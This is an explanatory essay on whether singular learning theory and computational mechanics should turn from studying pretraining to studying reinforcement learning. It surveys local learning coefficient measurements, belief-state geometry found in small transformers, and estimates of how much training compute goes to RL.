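# Whether foundational learning theory should shift its focus from pretraining to reinforcement learning

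## The two theories and the two stages of training

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics are mathematical theories of learning and prediction that a fairly small group of AI safety researchers has applied to neural networks since the early 2020s. Singular learning theory (SLT) comes from Bayesian statistics and concerns which of a network's many possible parameter settings a learner favours as data accumulates. Computational mechanics comes from physics and concerns what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. The early work dealt with networks that learn to predict a fixed body of data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, begin their training that way, but developers then train them further on their own output, using a reward instead of a text to predict. Theorists disagree, or at least could reasonably disagree,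 about whether to shift their focus to this second stage.

### Learning from text and learning from reward

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token throughout a large, fixed body of text. Its error on each token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 1/4 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of text, calculates which way to move each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) to lower the average loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats with the next batch.

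Post-training is all training after pretraining. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists the main parts of post-training: instruction tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples of good answers; preference tuning, which uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better; and reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check. In RL generally, a model acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely.

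*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines a few more terms needed for the mathematics of RL. A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a pretrained predictor is already a policy. A trajectory is one complete run of observations and actions, or, for a language model, one complete response. Each trajectory earns a total reward, and a policy's expected reward is the average total reward over the trajectories it generates. Regret is the highest attainable expected reward minus the current policy's expected reward.

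Policy gradient methods lower regret by following the slope of the expected reward. In its basic form, known as REINFORCE, the rule is

slope of expected reward = average, over trajectories from the current policy, of (reward of the trajectory × slope of the log-probability of the trajectory)

The environment's contribution to a trajectory's probability does not depend on the network's parameters, so the slope of the trajectory's log-probability is the sum of the slopes for the individual actions. For example, a developer might have the model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, run a checker that gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and adjust the parameters to make every token in the correct solutions more probable. A common refinement credits each action only with the reward that comes after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

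Pretraining also follows the gradient of a log-probability. If the text is fixed in advance and every piece has a reward of 1, the policy gradient becomes the pretraining rule. RL instead uses text that the model itself generates and weights each piece by a reward.

This second difference has large effects even in a toy case. Suppose a model has a single parameter and two possible outputs, X and Y, and the probability *p* of X rises with the parameter along the standard logistic curve. If the model trains on a fixed data set that contains only X, the gradient is 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.01 that is 0.99, close to its maximum. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for X and nothing for Y, the average gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0099 at the same *p*. This is a hundred times weaker because the model must produce X before a reward can reinforce it.

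| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data | People and other outside sources, before training starts | The model, by acting in an environment |
| Whether the distribution stays fixed | Yes | No, it shifts as the policy changes |
| What training optimises | Log-probability of the actual next token | Expected reward |
| Whether the best solution is known in advance | In principle yes: the true probabilities of the source | Usually not, and several different policies may tie |

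The contrasts are slightly oversimplified. Many RL systems store trajectories and learn from them later, as Elliott and colleagues point out, so some of the data comes from older versions of the policy. Nobody can write down the true probabilities of human text, but a theorist who builds an artificial data source can write down its ideal predictor before training begins, then look for signs of that predictor inside the trained network. In RL, a theorist can sometimes find the best policies for a small artificial world too, but the reward does not determine which of several equally good policies the network will learn, or what it needs to represent to carry one out.

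### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT over about two decades with his students and collaborators. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who brought it to AI alignment, gives an accessible account in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The theory concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings. As examples arrive, it shifts probability towards the settings that fit them. The distribution at any point is called the posterior.

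This process is simple for the models in most statistics textbooks, which are *regular*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, must be positive definite, so that every small change affects the distribution. As data accumulates, the posterior of a regular model narrows to a bell curve around the best parameter.

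Neural networks are *singular* because they break these conditions. Many of them contain units that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones. Doubling the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out doesn't change what the network computes. Murfet calls such symmetries boring, since every network of the same design has them. The interesting cases differ between solutions. If a solution doesn't use a certain unit because the weights leading out of it are zero, the weights leading in can take any value without changing the output. A solution that relies on the unit constrains those weights. Both solutions have the same number of parameters, but the one that leaves the unit idle is simpler in the sense that fewer of its weights are constrained.

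The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this. Near a solution, the volume of parameter space whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ as ε shrinks. Lau and colleagues illustrate it with two losses, each in two parameters. For *w*₁² + *w*₂² the coefficient is 1, so making the tolerance sixteen times stricter leaves a sixteenth of the volume. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ it is 1/4, and the same change leaves half. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time one halves the tolerated error. In a regular model, λ is always half the number of parameters. For slightly more general cases, Murfet's rule of thumb is that λ is half the number of squares in the loss near the solution. If there are ten parameters but the loss looks like a sum of eight squares, two directions are free and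 λ is 4.

The central result of SLT uses this coefficient to say where the posterior concentrates. For a region of parameter space around a solution,

F = nL + λ log n

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss per example at the solution, λ is the local learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. *F* is the free energy of the region. It is minus the logarithm of the total weight the region receives, so a Bayesian learner favours regions where *F* is low. The first term is the misfit and the second is the price of complexity.

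The formula follows from a rough calculation. The weight of a region is the sum, over its parameters, of the prior times e to the power −*n* × loss. Any parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/*n* contributes almost nothing. The rest fill a volume of about (1/*n*)^λ, by the definition of λ. The region's weight is therefore about e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is about *nL* + λ log *n*.

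The misfit term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only in proportion to log *n*, so the posterior can jump from one solution to another as *n* increases. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 2, and a complex one with a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 7. At 1,000 examples their free energies are about 314 and 338, and nearly all the posterior weight lies on the simple solution. At 10,000 examples they are about 3,018 and 2,964, and nearly all the weight lies on the complex one. The switch comes at around 4,200 examples, and it is abrupt because the relative weight depends exponentially on the difference in free energy. Researchers in the field call such a switch a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water, and generally expect learning to pass in stages from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

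The two-term formula is an approximation for large *n*. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the fuller version, which subtracts a multiple of log log *n* and leaves a remainder. Murfet told AXRP that in one small model he had studied, a term that depends on the prior and does not grow with *n* still mattered at the sample sizes used in the experiments. Exact coefficients are known for few models. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have obtained them for reduced-rank regression and for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear units that make ordinary networks powerful. The paper derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with nonlinear units.

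For real networks, researchers estimate the LLC instead. Lau and colleagues add random noise to the parameters, with a penalty on distance to keep them near the solution. They then measure the average rise in loss and multiply it by *n*/log *n*. A solution whose loss barely rises under this noise has a low LLC.

The largest gap is between Bayesian learning, which the theorems describe, and SGD, which developers use. Murfet acknowledged that no rigorous argument extends the theorems' predictions to SGD, so researchers can only treat them as hypotheses and test them. He also argued that the LLC is useful without that link, because the response of the loss to small disturbances is worth measuring whatever process produced the network. That seems right about measurement, but it does not justify using the free energy formula to explain why training reached one solution rather than another. The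 same gap will exist in RL.

### Computational mechanics

The physicist Jim Crutchfield and his colleagues developed much of computational mechanics, which grew within physics out of chaos theory and information theory. The theory starts from the rule that a predictor must distinguish two pasts if they lead to different probabilities for the entire future, and otherwise has no reason to. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers explain the theory in AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Shai trained as a neuroscientist, and Riechers is a physicist who took his doctorate in Crutchfield's group.

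The usual setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing a given sequence of symbols. A case with two states is small enough to work by hand.

The process has two states, A and B. In A it emits a 0 with probability 3/4 and a 1 with probability 1/4. In B these probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The observer knows all this but has no information about the starting state, so the initial belief state is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

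Suppose the first symbol is a 1. State B produces a 1 three times as often as A does, so by Bayes' rule the process was in A with probability 0.25 and in B with probability 0.75. It may have switched states since then, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The new belief state is therefore 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and the probability that the next symbol is another 1 is 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.575.

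The second symbol is a 0. Multiplying each belief by the chance of a 0 in that state gives 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.2625 for A and 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.1625 for B. Dividing A's figure by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.618 that the process was in A. Allowing again for a switch makes the belief state 0.571 for A and 0.429 for B, and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 falls to 0.465.

After seeing one 1 and one 0, the observer does not return to even odds, because the 0 is more recent and the state may have changed since the 1. If the symbols had come in the opposite order, the belief in A would have ended at 0.429. An observer who only counted symbols could not tell the two histories apart and would predict worse.

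With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three, it is a point in a triangle, and the points an observer can reach may form a fractal, a shape that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because each symbol updates the previous belief using the same few rules. Three hidden states are therefore enough to generate infinitely many belief states. Shai concludes that predicting a process can require far more structure than producing it. Riechers compares this to a fox and a mouse. The fox has to predict the mouse, and being able to act like one is not enough for that.

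To predict the next token well throughout a sequence, a network may have to keep information that only matters several tokens later. Suppose a source emits one symbol, then three coin flips, then repeats the first symbol. The first symbol doesn't help predict the flips, but a predictor that has discarded it will fail at the fifth step. Riechers cites a result that Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield published around 2001, which in modern terms implies that a system that predicts the next token as well as possible throughout a sequence also predicts the whole future as well as possible. Shai and Riechers therefore expected to find belief states inside trained language models, and *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (Shai, 2024) reports that they found them in small ones.

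SLT concerns how a network's parameters change during training, and its results depend on the network's architecture. Computational mechanics concerns what happens when a trained network, its parameters now fixed, reads a sequence, and it applies to any good predictor, whatever its design. But each theory relies on a feature of pretraining. In the standard form of SLT, every example comes independently from one unchanging source, so the loss has a fixed shape, which λ describes. The belief states of computational mechanics follow from a known source and a single correct way to predict it. Both assumptions hold less well when an agent's actions alter its own data.

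### How the theories reached AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Murfet was working on SLT out of scientific curiosity when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, asked him what it could offer the field. Murfet told AXRP that his first answer was nothing. He reconsidered as he read more about the alignment problem, since he already believed that AI systems would keep growing more capable. His account of how SLT might help starts from an argument he credits to Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. Developers try to align models mostly by changing the data they train on. Some patterns in the data, such as arithmetic, are deep and explain a great deal, and these may shape a network more firmly than the good behaviour developers add later. When circumstances change, the shallower patterns could be the ones that break.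 Finding out whether this is true would require understanding how structure in the data becomes structure in the network. Murfet admitted that he could not yet say exactly how this understanding would help with alignment.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) states the argument as a formal position and considers two replies, that alignment may not need such an understanding and that it may be out of reach. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), a survey of SLT, gives a more technical motive. In a singular model no parameter has a unique role, so inspecting the parameters is not enough to tell whether the model has learned what its designer intended. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians generally to study which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data.

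In Murfet's version of the argument, reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback is one more way of engineering the data, so the theory of prediction would cover much of post-training. This description is convenient, but it omits that in RL the model generates the data.

*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, October 2023) introduced a research organisation built on Murfet's agenda. Timaeus aimed to make fundamental progress on alignment using ideas from mathematics and the sciences. It began with SLT and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, and hoped eventually to produce safety evaluations based on an understanding of the model. Its leaders have since helped found a larger organisation, Resolution.

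Shai and Riechers founded Simplex in 2024, after Gietelink Oldenziel had pressed each of them on whether computational mechanics might apply to neural networks. Both were sceptical at first, because the theory deals with systems that evolve in time and the standard language model architecture has no internal loop. They were also uneasy about how quickly AI was advancing. In a funding proposal, Simplex planned to test the theory on larger networks and more realistic data, build benchmarks for interpretability methods from cases where the right answer is known, and develop a science of what AI systems can do. It acknowledged that the approach is limited because computational mechanics applies most naturally to optimal prediction, and real models do not predict optimally.

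### The choice

Both organisations therefore began with prediction at about the time when developers were adding RL. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that RL became a new focus in 2024 as a way to train models to reason in writing before they answer. By July 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had described RL as central to improving reasoning, while observing that researchers still mostly study it apart from the pretraining that comes before it.

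A theorist with limited time could stay with pretraining, on the grounds that the assumptions of both theories hold best there and that later training may only rearrange what pretraining has built. Another option is to move to RL, where models learn to act and to pursue a reward, because a theory of passive predictors may explain little of the behaviour that worries people most.

The remaining option is to extend one theory to both stages. Elliott and colleagues, most of them at Timaeus, have done this for SLT by replacing the loss with regret. Simplex has not gone as far with computational mechanics. The theory has a branch that covers systems with inputs as well as outputs, but Simplex's founders had not yet applied it to neural networks when they spoke to AXRP. Their mentor profile for MATS, a research training programme, does include the interpretability of RL models among the projects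 they might supervise (*Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*).

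## The case for staying with pretraining

The main argument for staying with pretraining is that prediction has a known best solution, at least when a theorist builds the data source. The theorist can then work out what a network should contain before training it, and inspect the trained network to check. A reward leaves much of what the network should contain undetermined.

This version of the argument is reconstructed from results published by researchers at Simplex and Timaeus. It is not a policy of either organisation.

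### Predictions made before training

The simplest test of this kind is in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a 2024 conference paper by Shai, Marzen and colleagues. They trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, using only sequences of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle.

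The researchers then examined the residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that a transformer holds at each position in a sequence and that every layer reads from and adds to. For each input, they recorded these activations *a* and calculated the correct belief state *b*. They then fitted a linear probe, using linear regression to find the weights *W* and constants *c* that brought *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *b*. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

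A regression on 64 numbers might produce such a pattern by chance, so they ran several controls. A probe fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

Mess3's belief states differ in their predictions for the next letter, so a network that tracked only next-letter probabilities could look much like one that tracked belief states. A second process repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give identical predictions for the next bit, so the two kinds of network would look different. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an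 R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept information that it would need only later, as computational mechanics implies a good predictor must.

The theory was less specific about where and how the network would store this information. In the second process, no single layer held the full geometry, and the researchers found it only by combining the activations of all layers. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the same process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Researchers had to discover by experiment that trained networks do represent them linearly, which is convenient for anyone who uses linear probes.

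A probe also can't show that the network uses what it stores. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer does. It had learned to predict the joint behaviour of two simple artificial agents, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. Probes recovered the belief state for each agent separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the stored belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, and the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. This is good causal evidence that the network uses its stored beliefs, although the same edit did not work well for some other processes they tried.

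Theorists have also predicted some of the mechanism. Belief updating proceeds step by step, but a transformer's attention handles all earlier positions at once. It adds up a contribution from each position, which can depend only on the information at that position. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the equations for optimal prediction to respect this restriction, then uses them to derive the attention patterns and the vectors that attention combines. Simplex reports that the activations after the first attention layer matched the predicted geometry well, though not perfectly.

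### Richer data sources

Real pretraining data comes from many sources, so a predictor has to infer both which source the text comes from and what state that source is in. Simplex used this to study in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task from the text in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

In Simplex's simplest example there are 29 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 1/30 to 29/30 in equal steps. Each sequence comes from one coin, and the predictor doesn't know which. Before any flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the coin is fair, the predictor's expected loss is then 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms), the lowest possible for that coin. If the first flip is a head, the predictor shifts towards coins that favour heads and gives another head a probability of 0.656. Its expected loss on the fair coin rises to 1.07 bits on the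 second flip and 1.09 on the third, and later falls back towards 1. The ideal predictor briefly gets worse at predicting this coin because it has to allow for all the others. Simplex found the same temporary rise in trained networks, and it was larger when training had included more coins.

The theory also implies that, with mixed sources, loss should fall roughly as a power law as the context gets longer, and it does in large language models. But this agreement is fairly weak evidence because a single source with a complicated grammar can also produce a power law, as Simplex acknowledges.

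Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), made a sharper prediction about mixtures. They used two versions of Mess3 with different settings as sources and drew each sequence from one of them. An ideal predictor's belief covers six hidden states, three for each source. Suppose it gives the first source a probability of 0.8, and that source's states would have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if it were active. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives the belief's entries for that source, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. As evidence builds up for one source, its triangle of beliefs grows and the other shrinks towards zero. Over many sequences, the points should therefore trace two cones.

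A linear probe of a four-layer transformer recovered the cones with an R² of about 0.985 on held-out sequences. The same procedure on an untrained network gave about 0.45, because even a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input, so an R² of 0.6 would be weak evidence here. Ray and colleagues note that a network could encode the same beliefs just as compactly in another shape, by storing the probability of each source separately. Their prediction of cones assumes that the network updates and reads out its beliefs linearly. The geometry was cleanest when the network started training with small weights.

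A larger difficulty, which Shai and colleagues conceded in 2024, is that belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network could avoid this problem if its data came from separable parts. For example, twenty independent parts with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states, but a predictor that tracks each part separately needs only 40 dimensions.

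In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks take this shortcut. They ran five small processes in parallel and turned each combination of outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking the joint state takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 10. The trained transformer needed 11 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint representation would need 135 to reach the same 95%. The result also held in a wider network that had plenty of room for the joint representation.

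They then added noise that made the parts inseparable, so that tracking them separately reduced accuracy. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later spread into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy when there was a lot of noise, but stayed at about ten when there was little. This reveals a bias in how the networks learn. Researchers could not have predicted the bias from the ideal predictor alone, but they could recognise it only because they knew the ideal.

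Theorists can also calculate what a network should represent when ordinary probabilities can't describe the data compactly. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to track the states of a minimal one. Simplex extended this idea to processes that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but can be described compactly with the mathematics of a single quantum bit. Networks running on ordinary computers learned the geometry of the compact description.

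The known optimum is a property of the data source, however, and a finite network may be unable to reach it. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the original experiment, and the probe's error fell steadily, roughly as a power law. When he trained one for 100 million steps, the error eventually started to rise again and seemed to be levelling off. The network may have been converging on a representation close to the ideal beliefs but not identical to them, though with a single long run this is still a guess. If it is right, computational mechanics also needs to account for what a given architecture can express, even for a process with three hidden states.

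### What the LLC adds

The evidence for SLT in pretraining is different. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text from a large public collection. The other had about 50,000 and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers drew a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve flattened out, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage. In the language model, they found the following.

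| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Components that attend to the previous token formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it |
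| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The regression model spent its first 1,000 steps learning the best answer that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. It kept improving on typical inputs until step 320,000, but over the same period it got worse on unusually large ones and its LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the LLC fell partly because a large share of the weights in a normalisation layer went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters.

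These results suggest that the LLC is a useful instrument. It identified stages without anyone specifying in advance what the network would learn, and repeated training runs divided into similar stages. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear boundaries between stages in the regression model.

But the LLC does not show what has changed. The researchers found that by searching afterwards, and a long enough search would probably find some change in almost any stretch of training. Finding a matching change afterwards is weaker evidence than calculating a fractal beforehand. Despite the word "drives" in its title, the paper also leaves it to future work to show that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

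The falling LLC is also awkward for the theory. In the usual account, learning moves from simple solutions to complex ones, so λ should rise. The free energy formula does allow λ to fall, because a lower λ at the same loss lowers the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. For these reasons, the argument from checkable predictions supports staying with pretraining more strongly for computational mechanics than for SLT.

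### The starting point of reinforcement learning

Even someone who only cares about RL has a reason to study pretraining, because RL starts from a pretrained model and can reinforce only the responses that this model produces. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a mathematics problem, a model that solves the problem one time in ten will get at least one correct answer 57% of the time. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, that probability falls to 0.8%. When all eight attempts fail, every reward is zero and the basic policy gradient leaves the parameters unchanged. The same RL procedure, with the same reward, can therefore work with one starting model and stall with another.

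The starting model can also keep its influence later in training. Developers sometimes add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes differences between the policy's output probabilities and those of a reference model, the model RL began from.

Simplex's work on mixtures gives some idea of what a theory of the pretrained model, RL's starting point, might contain. It suggests that the personas a language model can adopt are like sources in its training data, and that a prompt shifts the model's belief about which one is active. If RL mostly makes some of these sources more likely, a theory of pretraining would already describe the range of possible results, and a theory of RL would only need to explain how the probabilities change. If RL builds substantial new structure, a theory of pretraining would help much less. Much of the case for staying with pretraining depends on which of these is closer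 to the truth, which is an empirical question.

Even if the answer is favourable, theorists don't have to explain the starting point before they study RL. A researcher could take a pretrained model as given, measure its relevant properties, and study how RL changes them. So this argument gives some theorists, but not all, a reason to stay with pretraining.

### From artificial data to ordinary text

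The most obvious objection is that nearly all these results come from tiny networks or artificial data. The 2024 experiments used hidden Markov models with three to five states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Commercial language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody knows what hidden states lie behind human writing, or whether hidden states are even the right way to describe it.

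*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) reports a search for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters. Levinson, an independent researcher whose project Simplex supported, could not calculate the right geometry in advance, so he looked for plausible candidates. He first extracted 16,384 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. He then grouped features that pointed into similar subspaces and looked for groups whose activity filled out a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs about three or more hidden states would. Thirteen groups met his criteria.

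A triangle can also appear when three unrelated features respond to different kinds of text. Levinson argued that if the model was tracking a mixture of possibilities, the position inside the triangle should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. He tested this separately on examples near the corners and examples in the interior. Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one test, and two passed both. He also tested three random groupings of features, and none passed.

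Levinson also tried to steer the model by pushing its activations towards a chosen corner. Another language model then judged whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. One group passed a prediction test and had the highest steering score, 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corners of its triangle seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. However, one random grouping scored 0.358, the judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner, and inside the triangle a single feature predicted better than position did.

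Levinson calls these findings preliminary and says they do not confirm that Gemma tracks belief states. He is right to be cautious, and the comparison with random groupings is perhaps weaker than he suggests. None of the three random groups passed, but if the five passes had been spread by chance over all sixteen groups, that would happen about 29% of the time. The random groups were also larger, with 38 features on average against 15, so they had more chances to include a single feature that beat the triangle. The study covers one layer of one model. It shows that a search in a large model is feasible and that some groups carry information no single feature has, but it does not establish that this information reflects belief states.

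A test on natural text needs a substitute for the known source. Levinson proposes building data sets in which researchers can reliably label the hidden variable, such as who is speaking. This is easier in domains between Mess3 and ordinary prose, such as board games. Shai and colleagues observe that in a game like chess, the board position largely serves as the belief state, and other researchers have already found representations of board positions inside transformers trained on records of Othello games.

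### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Another objection to SLT is that it describes Bayesian learning, while networks are trained with SGD. The difference matters most at a phase transition. A Bayesian posterior covers the whole parameter space, so its probability mass can move to a distant region as soon as the free energy there is lower. SGD holds one parameter setting and changes it in small steps. In the earlier example, a network at the simple solution might stay there long after the posterior had moved to the complex one, if every small step away raised the loss. SGD might also never have reached the simple solution.

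Hoogland and colleagues accept that the general connection between Bayesian learning and SGD "remains to be understood". They treat the Bayesian theory as an analogy that suggested where to put the stage boundaries, and they give two reasons to take the analogy seriously. First, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that both Bayesian learning and SGD jump between ways of encoding data in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, and that the estimated LLC changes suddenly when they do. Second, flat directions in a landscape can make a system moving over it develop in stages, a result from the study of dynamical systems that doesn't depend on Bayesian theory. Biologists have seen this in living systems, which, like neural networks, are large and noisy.

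These reasons strengthen Murfet's case for the LLC as a measurement. But one set of experiments on small autoencoders is weak evidence that the free energy formula can be used to calculate when a language model will change.

Moving to RL would not remove the problem, and small predictors are probably the best place to work on it. A researcher can run Bayesian sampling and SGD on the same loss and compare the solutions they reach. In RL it would be harder to tell whether a mismatch came from the learning rule or from changes in the data during training.

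Computational mechanics avoids most of this objection, but it still needs training to reach a good predictor. The networks that ended up using ten dimensions when more would have been better show that the course of training affects the result.

### How to read the unfinished work

Supporters of staying with pretraining can point to four open problems: why the LLC falls, how SGD relates to the Bayesian theory, what a network represents when it can't reach the optimum, and whether belief states appear in models of ordinary text. On one reading, these are reasons to finish the work on pretraining first. Researchers who applied the theories to RL now would still face all four problems, along with new ones. If an RL experiment then failed, they wouldn't know whether the theory was wrong only about RL or had already been wrong about networks before it was applied there.

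The same list can also support doubt about the method. In the two years between the fractal in Mess3 and Levinson's five groups of features, successes on artificial data multiplied much faster than those on natural text. Many of the later experiments reuse Mess3 or close variants. Perhaps the theories work because experimenters choose data that suits the theories. If so, staying with pretraining would produce more elegant results about toy processes, and moving to RL wouldn't help either, since a method that fails with a fixed target is unlikely to do better with a moving one. It would make more sense to try different tools.

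Progress so far fits both readings, though not equally for the two theories. Computational mechanics has passed a series of risky tests on artificial data, and the main open question is whether the results transfer to natural text. SLT has fewer successful advance predictions about transformers, so its supporters have more to prove before they can say that the theory only needs completing. A data set of natural text with known hidden variables would help settle the question for computational mechanics. If networks that predict such text well did not track those variables in anything like the calculated geometry, that would count heavily against the method, and it would be much easier to learn this in pretraining than in RL.

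## The case for moving to reinforcement learning

If theorists wait until they understand pretraining before turning to RL, the training they most need to explain may no longer be pretraining. Developers have been putting more compute into RL, and they have traced some of their models' most worrying behaviour to it. Goals and plans also seem to belong to agents more than to predictors. This case for moving now is reconstructed from company reports, outside estimates and the theory of agents, none of which was intended as advice to researchers in SLT or computational mechanics.

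### How much compute goes into RL

Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses, measured in arithmetic operations or in GPU hours, the hours that specialised chips spend working. Companies rarely publish how they divide it between training stages. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) give partial breakdowns for models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated RL's share for several other models. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, relays a more recent claim by Cursor about its coding model Composer 1.5.

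| Model | Compute for RL | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours (0.2%) for all post-training | Disclosed |
| Olmo 3 32B | A minority of GPU hours, but a "non-trivial share", for all post-training and repeated testing | Disclosed, without an exact split |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% of its base model's pretraining | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of its base model's pretraining | Nvidia's GPU hours, Epoch AI's comparison |
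| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% of its base model's pretraining | Epoch AI's estimate from Microsoft's report |
| o3 | Ten times as much as o1, share unknown | OpenAI's graph, Epoch AI's interpretation |
| Composer 1.5 | More than its base model's pretraining | Second-hand report of Cursor's disclosure |

The figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning may understate what RL normally requires, because Nvidia and Microsoft first trained these models to imitate reasoning generated by other models.

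The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is probably too high because it assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a total of 5.3 million responses for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL from the same base model. If every response had been 32,000 tokens long, about the length of R1's longest reasoning chains, the total would be 170 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the assumed number. Unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero, RL's share was closer to 2% than to 20%.

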